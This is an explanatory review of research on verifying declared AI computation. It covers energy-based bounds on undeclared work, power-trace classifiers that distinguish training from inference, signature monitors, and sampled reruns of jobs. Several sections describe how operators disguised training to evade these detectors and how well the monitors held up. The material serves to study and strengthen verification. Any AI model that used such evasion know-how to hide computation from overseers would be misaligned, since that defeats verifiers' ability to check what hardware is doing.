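The value of $r$ depends on how the circuits work. When a bit changes between 0 and 1, the chip charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes an amount of energy proportional to the square of the voltage. Let $c$ be the total capacitance of the circuits, $\alpha$ the fraction of it that switches in each clock cycle, $V$ the voltage and $f$ the clock speed. The switching power is then $\alpha c V^2 f$. A chip that completes $k$ operations per cycle performs $F = kf$ operations per second, so

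$$r = \frac{\alpha c V^2 f}{kf} = \frac{\alpha c V^2}{k}$$

The clock speed cancels out, so a faster clock raises the energy per operation only through the higher voltage it usually needs.

To find out how much $r$ varies, Kimpson and colleagues had an A100 multiply matrices in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory placement. They divided the energy used by the number of operations, which is $2m^3$ for two square matrices with $m$ rows. The lowest result was 0.786 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation and the highest was 19.5, about 25 times as much. One joule could therefore correspond to anywhere from 51 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

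| What changes | Effect on energy per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 8-bit to 32-bit | 13.5-fold | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88-fold | Measured |
| Where the data are stored | 1.04-fold | Measured for large matrix multiplications |
| Voltage | About 1.5-fold | Estimated |

Number format matters most because longer numbers need more circuitry for each operation. Data values also matter because multiplying varied numbers switches many more bits than multiplying zeros.

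Memory has a small effect only in this type of work. Reading from a chip's main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory next to the arithmetic units, but a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much bigger effect in work limited by memory speed, such as generating text for a single user.

They assumed that the voltage can move about 10% either way, which gives a voltage figure of $(1.1/0.9)^2 \approx 1.5$. They could not measure it because the computing centre where they ran the tests did not let them set the clock speed.

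### How much undeclared work a meter could miss

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much work a chip could do beyond what its operator declared without making its energy reading look suspicious. They assume that the verifier has an accurate reading and has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran and which number format it used.

Let $C_d$ be the number of declared operations, each costing between $r_{\text{low}}$ and $r_{\text{high}}$. The overhead energy is uncertain too, by an amount $\Delta E_0$. The verifier can object only if the reading exceeds the most that honest work could have used, so it has to allow for $r_{\text{high}}$ and the highest overhead. If the declared work in fact cost $r_{\text{low}}$ and the overhead was at its lowest, the difference could have paid for undeclared operations. With $r_u$ as the lowest cost of an undeclared operation, their number $C_u$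 satisfies

$$C_u \le \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_d + \Delta E_0}{r_u}$$

It helps to express everything as a share of $C_{\max}$, the number of operations the chip could do in the same period at its peak rate in the declared format. Let $h = C_d/C_{\max}$ be the declared utilisation. The energy reading then limits undeclared work to $sh + b$, where

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}}{r_u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{r_u F_{\max}}$$

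Here $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in the overhead power and $F_{\max}$ is the peak rate in the declared format.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a fraction $h$ of the period, which leaves at most $1-h$. If the undeclared work uses a format that runs $\gamma$ times as fast, it can add no more than $(1-h)\gamma$. Both limits apply, so the bound is the smaller of the two:

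$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,sh + b,\; (1-h)\gamma\,\right]$$

For declared work in 16-bit numbers, Kimpson and colleagues measured costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The cheapest additional operations, with 8-bit integers, cost 0.51. The idle chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts depending on what it had just been doing, and after a 5% allowance for meter error the uncertainty came to 41.2 watts. The A100's peak is 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit integers. This gives

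$$s = \frac{2.19 - 1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14 \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} \approx 0.26 \qquad \gamma = \frac{624}{312} = 2$$

The picojoules and the trillions of operations cancel in the formula for $b$. The energy limit rises with $h$, because more declared work brings more uncertainty about its cost, while the time limit falls. The bound is therefore highest where the two are equal:

$$2.14h + 0.26 = 2(1-h) \quad \Rightarrow \quad h \approx 0.42, \quad \beta \approx 1.16$$

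So the verifier could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of what the chip can do in the declared format. The figure exceeds 100% because 58% of the chip's time is free and 8-bit operations run twice as fast as those in the declared format. For one A100 over one day, $C_{\max}$ is about $2.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The operator would have declared $1.1 \times 10^{19}$ of them, and the verifier could not rule out another $3.1 \times 10^{19}$ undeclared operations.

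The table shows how the two limits change with declared utilisation.

| Declared utilisation $h$ | Limit from energy | Limit from time | Bound $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.70 | 1.76 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 2.40 | 0 | 0 |

A verifier can calculate the time limit from the type of chip and the length of the period, without a meter, so the meter adds nothing above 42% utilisation. It is most useful for chips that the operator says are idle, where it reduces the possible undeclared work from 2.00 to 0.26. Ordinary training, at around 40% utilisation, is close to the worst point.

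The bound is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the undeclared work all use as few resources as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. It also assumes that undeclared work could fill all the remaining time at the chip's published peak speed, which few jobs approach. When Kimpson and colleagues replaced the published peaks with the speeds they achieved themselves, the bound fell from 1.16 to 0.91. But matched tests on an A100 showed that the true maximum is at least 0.41, so cautious assumptions don't fully explain the weakness.

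### What would narrow the bound

The verifier can reduce the bound by learning more about the declared work or making assumptions about the undeclared work. Each row in this table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Bound $\beta$ | Can a verifier rely on it today? |
|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 | Only with a separate check |
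| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-execution | 0.34 | No, because it requires the chip's clock speed |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as a tested piece of a language model | 0.071 | Only as an assumption |
| The chip was never in its lowest-power idle state | 0.059 | Only as an assumption |

In re-execution, the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used, which removes most of the uncertainty about how much the work requires. Some uncertainty remains because no two chips are exactly alike. Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s and found differences of 2% to 3%. They therefore assume a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which reduces $s$ from 2.14 to about 0.10 and the bound to 0.34. They suggest that if the verifier's chips came from a different manufacturer, the uncertainty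 might be 0.2 picojoules and the bound about 0.54.

However, the operator may have used a different clock speed, and therefore a different voltage. Unless the verifier knows the speed, re-execution only lowers the bound to about 1. In principle, the chip could sign its clock readings, the data centre could fix the clock speed, or an antenna beside the rack could detect the clock's frequency from radio emissions. Kimpson and colleagues think none of these methods can be deployed at present. The figures of 0.34 and below therefore describe what a verifier might achieve with better equipment.

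The largest remaining reduction in the bound comes from assuming that the operator would only hide useful computation. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which accomplishes nothing. For a more realistic figure, Kimpson and colleagues took a layer of the language model Pythia-6.9B, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. Each additional operation then used at least 2.53 picojoules, so the same spare energy would power only a fifth as many, and the bound falls to 0.071. They tested only two configurations of this layer and don't claim that all useful work takes as much energy.

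The final step excludes the low overhead of a cold, idle chip, on the grounds that the chip was working throughout. This reduces the uncertainty in overhead from 41.2 to 31.3 watts and the bound to 0.059. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead, so a trusted on-site sensor that measured it directly could halve the bound again, to 0.030.

Kimpson and colleagues also consider an operator who secretly trains a frontier model and therefore has to use 16-bit numbers. Undeclared operations would then use more resources and run no faster than declared ones, and the bound would be 0.66 without re-execution or 0.23 with it. Assuming 16-bit training may be reasonable for an A100 but is a poor assumption for newer chips, since *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* describes training in 4-bit numbers. The Rubin GPU's 4-bit peak is 8.75 times its 16-bit peak. If declared work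 still used 16-bit numbers and nothing else in the formula changed, that ratio would raise the worst case from 1.16 to about 1.93. If 4-bit operations also used fewer resources, the worst case would rise further.

Even 0.059 is a lot of computation in a large cluster. At their 16-bit peak, the 20,000 H100s could perform about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 90 days, and 5.9% of that is about $9 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold. This only illustrates the scale, because the measurements come from one chip model, the A100, and other chips will have different values. Kimpson and colleagues also have not extended the formula from one chip to a building, where the operator can choose how to distribute declared work among thousands of chips.

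The energy readings came from the A100's built-in counter, for which NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure. An inspector's external meter would also measure the energy used by cooling and lost in the power supply, which would make the overhead more uncertain and the bound wider. If the operator can vary the clock speed more than it varied in these tests, the bound could be wider still.

All these calculations use only the total energy over a period. A record of how the power rose and fell contains more information, because there is a limit to how fast a chip can change its power and because training repeats in a regular pattern. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier could use such a record to tighten the bound, and that the record may be more useful for identifying the type of work than for measuring the amount.

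## Telling training from inference

The total energy a chip uses puts only a loose limit on how much computation it did, but changes in its power draw can reveal what kind. Distinguishing training from inference matters because most of the hardware mechanisms Ansari reviewed target training. If a verifier couldn't recognise training, a company could declare that its chips were answering customers' questions while they trained a new model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognises training from the chip's own telemetry, and Gargiulo and Kulp's from the current in its power cables.

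### Physical fingerprints of training

Training and inference use the same circuits for the same kind of arithmetic, but in a different order. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded power ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and 405 runs of inference. In the recordings, the forward pass is a short burst of high power, and the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, is longer and less even. Power also drops sharply whenever the program pauses to save a copy of the model.

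The clearest sign of training is a brief dip in power during the parameter update, while the chip waits for its memory. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the current during the update differs from that during the forward and backward passes mainly at frequencies below 200 Hz.

Training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference, and an operator can change when that energy is used but can't avoid using it. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use can therefore also reveal training. However, a verifier with only a power meter doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed, and training on a million tokens takes about as many operations as reading three million tokens of prompts. The ratio of arithmetic to memory use doesn't reliably distinguish training from inference either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them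 had a ratio within the range for training. The order and timing of the work are therefore more informative than its average level.

Inference can also produce repeating power cycles. Wang and colleagues found that this happens when a server always has the same number of requests in progress, because the requests tend to start and finish together. Power doesn't fall to idle as long as new requests keep arriving. With sparse or bursty traffic, though, the chips go idle between requests, so a deep drop in power doesn't prove that they are training a model.

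### How a classifier works

Because no single feature is decisive, both groups combine many. They take recordings whose contents they know, cut them into short windows, and calculate features for each window, such as how much the power varies or how regularly it repeats. They then fit a random forest, a collection of several hundred decision trees. Each tree classifies a window by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its features, and the forest's output is the most common classification.

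Both classifiers first determine whether the chip is doing AI work and, if it is, whether that work is training or inference. In Rahman and Tajdari's version, the second step ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, so that it doesn't simply memorise how many watts a particular chip draws.

The researchers then test the classifier on recordings they didn't use to fit it. All the windows from one run have to go in the same set, either fitting or test. Otherwise the test set would contain near-copies of the fitting examples, and the score would be too high.

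Let $TP$ be the number of training windows that the classifier flags, $FN$ the training windows it misses, $FP$ the other windows it wrongly flags, and $TN$ the other windows it correctly passes. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Accuracy depends on the mix of work in the test. In Gargiulo and Kulp's main set of recordings, 510 of 930 were training, so a program that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time. At a site where 99% of the chips run inference, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but have a recall of zero, because it would miss all the training. Recall and the false-positive rate are more useful to a verifier. By changing how confident the classifier must be before it flags a window, the verifier can accept more false positives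 to get higher recall, or the reverse.

### The telemetry classifier

Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs of about 160 workloads on nine NVIDIA GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs as something else.

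The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of 30-second windows, with a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. Cutting the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. The test included disguised training, but mostly of kinds that other runs in the classifier's training data had covered, so these figures measure its performance on familiar kinds of workload.

How well a classifier distinguishes training from inference on new chips depends on which chips its examples came from. A classifier fitted to one data-centre GPU model was more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models. One fitted to a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips, no better than guessing. Fitting to eight of the nine models and testing on the ninth gave at least 99.4% accuracy. That figure probably overstates how well the method transfers, because the classifier had already seen many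 of the same programs running on the other eight.

Both studies tested only NVIDIA chips, but Amazon, Google and Huawei run large sites on chips of their own design. Some classifiers transferred badly even between NVIDIA products, so a verifier will probably need new recordings for each of these other chips.

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against dishonest operators in five rounds. In each round, they invented disguises that beat the current version, then refitted it with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise, and estimated performance against a new disguise by leaving one family out of the fitting at a time. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises invented without access to the classifier's internal workings, and 92.2% for all disguises. The worst result was 43%, for a family whose inventors had studied the previous version of the classifier.

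Once the classifier had been trained on examples from a family of disguised runs, it identified all the runs in that family. Whichever side adapted last therefore has the advantage, so a verifier has good reason to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

The low scores came from training on a single GPU. When disguised training used several GPUs, the classifier recognised at least 99.6% of it, partly because of the traffic between the chips. This is reassuring for large models, which nobody can train on one GPU. Some disguises also left traces outside the GPU. In tests on a desktop computer, these disguises made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 during ordinary AI and scientific work. A meter on the whole server could therefore catch some training that doesn't show up in the GPU's readings.

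### The current classifier

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary five-second recordings of the current into one H200, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI activity. Their classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work, and it was right for 97% of recordings on models that weren't used to fit it. This isn't directly comparable with Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2%, which concerns only whether a window was training.

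They then made 680 recordings of training under four disguises and tested the classifier on each disguise without showing it examples of that disguise. It recognised at least 99% of the training under three of them, and 48% to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that checks directly for the dip during the parameter update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp set the rule's threshold so that it caused no extra false alarms on their ordinary recordings, but it did cause extra false alarms when they set the threshold on some recordings and tested it on others.

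The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. A 90-day run would therefore take 125 to 293 days on the same chips. To finish on time, the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, which would make the site easier to find. The slowdown is a serious problem for a company racing to build a frontier model, but an operator adapting an existing model on spare chips might accept it.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier independently and got less favourable results. Kimpson first refitted it to the original data at a lower sampling rate and got 90.8% accuracy. The inference recordings in that data covered only prompt reading, not token generation. Kimpson then applied the classifier to new recordings of an H200 running a small language model. A version fitted without disguised examples wrongly flagged 2.4% of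 ordinary prompt reading as training and completely missed one of three disguised training runs. A version fitted with disguised examples caught all three runs but also flagged every window of ordinary prompt reading as training.

Kimpson used only one small model and different recording equipment from the original, so Gargiulo and Kulp's system might do better. But the result shows that training a classifier to detect disguised workloads can make it wrongly flag honest ones that were missing from its training examples, even if it scores well on the original recordings.

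### False alarms across 10,000 chips

A false-positive rate of 3% sounds low, but a verifier would apply it to a great many chips. At an honest site with 10,000 chips, each check would produce

$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 = 300\ \text{false alarms}$$

Suppose instead that 100 of the chips are secretly being used for training. With 98.9% recall, the classifier would flag 99 of them, along with 297 of the other 9,900, so three-quarters of the alarms would be false. If it checked every chip every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, it would raise 864,000 false alarms a day at the site with no secret training, far more than any team of inspectors could investigate.

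Repeated checks help only if the verifier combines them sensibly. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest chip raises at least one alarm in $k$ checks is

$$1 - 0.97^k$$

An honest chip has a 26% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10 checks and a 95% chance in 100, so acting on every alarm would soon put almost all chips under suspicion. Counting alarms works much better. In 100 checks, which take 50 minutes, an honest chip would raise about 3 alarms, while a chip doing disguised training that the classifier recognises 43% of the time would raise about 43. The table compares several rules, again assuming independent errors.

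| Rule for flagging a chip | Honest chips flagged out of 10,000 | Chance of catching the disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm in a single check | 300 | 43% |
| At least 1 alarm in 100 checks | About 9,500 | Nearly 100% |
| At least 3 alarms in 5 checks | About 3 | 37% |
| At least 15 alarms in 100 checks | Far fewer than 1 | Nearly 100% |

This calculation depends mostly on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong. The 3% rate might mean that 3% of honest jobs look like training all the time. The same 300 chips would then raise an alarm at every check, and no rule based on counting alarms would clear them. The 43% is an average over three variants of one disguise, and the classifier might miss one of them every time.

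In Kimpson's measurements, a classifier of Gargiulo and Kulp's type, refitted to the monitored GPU, checked a five-second window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It wrongly flagged at most about 1.5% of windows of ordinary text generation. If its errors had been independent, it would have raised roughly one false alarm every eight hours, but it raised three in 29 minutes. One reason is that successive windows shared four of their five seconds, so an odd moment in the recording affected several at once. The test was short, but it suggests that a verifier should space out its checks and measure the false-alarm rate over days of real work.

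Persistent false alarms are at least easier to resolve. If 300 chips raise alarms because they all run the same unusual job, the verifier can investigate that job once and add it to the classifier's examples.

### Power at the level of a data centre

Both classifiers need a reading from each GPU, and neither study went beyond a single server with eight GPUs. Measuring the power draw of a whole building would take far fewer instruments and would make synchronised training stand out. If 10,000 chips each swing by 100 watts in step, the total swings by a megawatt. If they swing at random times, the changes mostly cancel and the total varies by something like 10 kilowatts, because the sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

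Measurements from large clusters support this. Vercellino and colleagues cite a study of cloud data centres in which training clusters' peak power came within about 3% of the maximum because the chips peaked together, while inference clusters left about 21% of the maximum unused.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use this synchronisation to look for training in the power supply of a whole facility. Training repeats about once a second in their model, but the pace drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency fails. Their method divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and looks for a rhythm that changes only slowly from one frame to the next. It gives each possible path through the frames a score and keeps the highest:

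$$V = \max_{f_1,\dots,f_N} \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(f_j) - \sum_{j=2}^{N} \frac{|f_j - f_{j-1}|}{\Delta f}\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of frames and $f_j$ is the frequency that the path takes in frame $j$. $L_j(f_j)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the power variation at that frequency is above the frame's typical level. The subtracted term penalises jumps in frequency by one point for each step of $\Delta f = 0.0625$ cycles per second. A steady or slowly drifting rhythm therefore scores highly, while random fluctuations score poorly because following them takes too many jumps.

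With the threshold set to give false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, even when the pace drifted a lot. A fixed-frequency test's detection rate fell from 98% to 23% with moderate drift. The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Meta's power-control system takes one reading a second and averages over seven seconds, so its existing data would be too coarse.

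To reach one verdict on a long run, Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows in a way that controls the overall false-alarm rate. For each window they calculate $p$, the share of simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and convert it to

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

The test multiplies these values together and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window in the top 1% has $p = 0.01$ and multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough. An ordinary window with $p = 0.5$ multiplies it by about 0.7, which gradually cancels the effect of a chance high score. In 2,000 simulated days of honest work, the test raised three false alarms.

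They also tried eight kinds of disguise, most of which had little effect. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows. The combined test still caught 44% of these runs within an hour and 87% within a day, but watching longer would not have caught most of the rest. In a small experiment, training a model to the same quality with this disguise took 81% to 93% more computation.

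All the power data in this study are simulated. The training part of the simulation draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed the inference part themselves and didn't check it against real recordings. Their simulated inference has no regular rhythm, whereas Wang and colleagues recorded one in real inference when the number of requests was constant. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated other loads that do repeat regularly, including periodic inference requests and a non-AI program, their detectors classified them as training at least 97% of the time. The false-alarm rate at a real site is therefore likely to be higher than the 1% found in this study. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) simulates a site's power use from measurements of real inference servers, which could provide a harder test.

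The method also searches only for cycles between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds long, but *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* considers training cycles of up to ten seconds. A verifier could search for longer cycles by analysing longer frames. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw for the grid's benefit is a bigger obstacle, since it would weaken the signal even if the operator had nothing to hide. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

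### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise as training because a chip may spend most of its time generating attempts at tasks, which is physically inference. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main reinforcement stage, generation took 373 of the 462 seconds in a typical training step for the smaller of two models, and 770 of 889 seconds for the larger. In a short earlier stage, generation took only 37% and 23% of the time, so the share varies a great deal with the task and the length of the answers.

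Suppose that a verifier examines a random 30-second window from the main stage, and that each step does its generation in one block. The chance that the window contains nothing but generation is

$$\frac{373-30}{462} \approx 74\%$$

for the smaller model and 83% for the larger one. A perfect classifier would label these windows as inference and be correct. The verifier has to watch for at least a whole step to be sure of including a parameter update, which means about 8 minutes for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation alone typically takes 15 to 20 minutes per step for a leading reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Brief spot checks could easily miss training of this kind, while continuous monitoring should catch it if the same chips also do the updates.

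Increasingly, some of the chips in a training run never do a backward pass. In the reinforcement learning systems that *ReFlow* describes, some chips only generate attempts, while others update the model. A verifier who monitored every chip at the site could still find the ones doing the updates, but would greatly underestimate the size of the training run by counting only those. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the reinforcement stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training in the project, and most of the 1,697 went into generation.

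Generating answers for training may produce a recognisable pattern in a site's power use. Gholipour and colleagues explain that when the update has to wait for every attempt to finish, a few very long answers hold up the whole batch, and chips that finish early sit idle. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, the larger model's answers averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384. Power should therefore fall towards the end of each batch and jump when the next one starts, unlike at a site running a chatbot for a steady stream of users. Systems that overlap generation with updates would blur this pattern, and the regular delivery of new parameters over the network may then be a better clue than power.

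Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the ordinary training they recorded, so their detection rates don't apply to it. Ansari warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two converge. That has arguably happened already when reinforcement learning generates outputs on separate chips, because generating them is part of training only if the results are used for training.

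## Confirming that declared work is the work done

A verifier doesn't have to recognise every kind of training if the operator must declare all the work its chips do. The verifier instead has to check that the declared work ran and that no other work did. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other. An operator could have perfect records of every customer request it answered and still be training an undeclared model on chips it left out of those records.

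### The signature check

In a signature check, the verifier records each kind of permitted work on the operator's own chips. It then monitors those chips and raises an alarm when the signal differs from the recordings. Unlike a classifier trained on labelled examples, the check doesn't need recordings of AI training or guesses about how an operator might disguise it. Kimpson tested a signature check in the same November 2026 study as the classifiers, using 23.4 hours of electrical current recorded from an H200.

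The declared work was a language model of 168 million parameters reading prompts and generating text, plus periods when the chip was idle. Kimpson fitted an isolation forest to recordings of this work. An isolation forest is a collection of decision trees that split the data at random points. An unusual five-second window takes fewer splits to separate from the others than a typical one, so it gets a higher score. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. As in Kimpson's classifier tests, the alarm is raised when three windows out of five are flagged.

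The check flagged at least 99.9% of windows containing training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson tested continuous monitoring by inserting training episodes, each 5 seconds to 4 minutes long, into declared text generation. The monitor caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. The test day included no prompt reading. Kimpson saw no false alarms while the chip was generating text, but so short a test is consistent with a true rate of up to 6.3 an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

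An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when Kimpson ran undeclared programs unrelated to AI. A new model or a software update might set it off too. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

Declared and undeclared work also had close scores. Declared windows scored from 0.39 to 0.68, and training and other undeclared work scored from 0.66 to 0.71. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adapts a disguise to the detector, or the disguise that had most reduced detection by earlier classifiers. A company serving dozens of models would have to declare and record each one, and nobody has measured how the check performs with a list that long.

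### Faulty reference recordings

The check depends on the recordings of permitted work, called the reference. If inspectors record text generation but forget an idle chip, idling looks unusual. When idle time was missing from the reference, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of declared idle time. This made the monitor useless, but the failure was obvious, and the verifier could fix it by recording the missing work.

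A corrupted reference is more dangerous. If the operator runs training during the recording, the monitor may treat training as normal, or the threshold may rise above the scores that hidden training reaches. The monitor then misses hidden training, but it raises no alarms during declared work, just like a working monitor. Carelessness can have the same effect. In one test, Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out when fitting the model, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

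The verifier therefore has to witness the recording and make sure the operator cannot train during it. It can also test the monitor by running known training. Kimpson's working monitor flagged 100% of such training, while the monitor that had missed every episode flagged 0.17%. But a partly blinded monitor can flag ordinary training and still miss disguised training, so the test training has to resemble what an operator would try to hide.

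Recordings should also cover several days. When a short recording from one session was used as the reference, 29% of text generation from other days was flagged as unusual, compared with 11% of the rest of that session. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes recording the signatures on the verifier's hardware. This would stop the operator from interfering, but the signatures would have to match those of chips the verifier hadn't recorded.

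### Re-running a sample of the work

Two models of the same size probably draw very similar current, so a signature can't confirm which one ran. To check that, the verifier can repeat part of the computation. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for training. The chip's firmware occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in its memory, and the operator keeps enough records to show which training run produced them. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the operator to account for the snapshots. If an undeclared run used 2% of an operator's chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them with probability

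$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 95\%$$

provided that the firmware saved a snapshot during the run. Shavit's plan also requires monitoring of the chip supply chain, to keep the inventory complete.

Checking the operator's account of a job works as follows:

1. While the job runs, the operator sends the verifier hashes of its inputs, code and outputs and, for training, of regular checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters). The records must also include anything else that affects the result, such as random seeds and the order of the training data.
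2. Later, the verifier picks segments at random. A segment might be the training between two checkpoints or the answer to one customer request.
3. The operator supplies the full records for those segments. The verifier checks them against the hashes, which prevents the operator from rewriting the records once it knows which segments matter.
4. The verifier reruns each segment from its starting checkpoint or prompt.
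5. The verifier compares the result with the checkpoint or output that the operator committed to.

If the verifier reruns each segment with probability $q$, and $f$ segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - (1-q)^f$$

| Share of segments rerun | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 100 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
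| 10% | 10% | 65% | More than 99.9% |

Rerunning 1% of a 90-day training run on 20,000 H100s would keep about 200 H100s busy for the same period. For inference, rerunning a much smaller share can be enough, because a popular service produces so many records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. That holds whether the operator has a million records or a billion.

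The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. Cankaya's working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the rule that cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. A 63% chance deters an operator if the penalty is more than 1.6 times the gain. At 1%, the penalty would have to be more than 100 times the gain. Random checks are therefore weak against a single false segment, and one segment could be enough to insert parameters from an undeclared run into the record. The verifier can partly make up for this by always rerunning the segments in which the parameters changed most.

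The rerun also needs a place that both sides trust. The operator has to believe that its parameters and customer data won't leak, and the verifier has to believe the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "a tall order". Cankaya proposes rerunning the work at the monitored site, on computers with no outside connection. Devices from different suppliers would repeat and compare the critical calculations, and only results in an agreed form would leave the building.

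### Why honest reruns differ

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the sum rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the chip model, the software and how many requests the server is processing at once, and a different order can give a slightly different result. Even a tiny difference can change which token a language model picks, and every later token is then based on different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model given the same prompt 1,000 times, with no random choice of tokens, produced 80 different answers.

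One solution is to perform the additions in a fixed order. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this across different GPUs, so that honest runs match to the last bit. The library slowed large matrix multiplications by less than 30%, but a one-billion-parameter language model took about 60% longer to train or run on an A100. *LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens at normal speed, then replays them with the additions in a fixed order and corrects any that differ before the user receives them. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's inference repeatable with little apparent loss of speed. Fixing the order may therefore soon slow models less than Arun and colleagues found.

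The alternative is to accept small differences and measure them. Karvonen and colleagues have the operator and verifier use the same random seed, which removes nearly all the freedom in choosing tokens. At each position, the model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a setting called temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total. If the verifier would have picked token $v$ and the operator reported token $o$, the difference is

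$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_o + T g_o)$$

The value of $\delta$ is zero when the two tokens match, as they did more than 98% of the time, and small when rounding changed a close choice between tokens. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the result with the range for honest runs. Within 300 tokens, this distinguished the declared model from a version compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly. For one model, smaller changes were harder to detect when honest runs came from two types of GPU, because honest results varied more.

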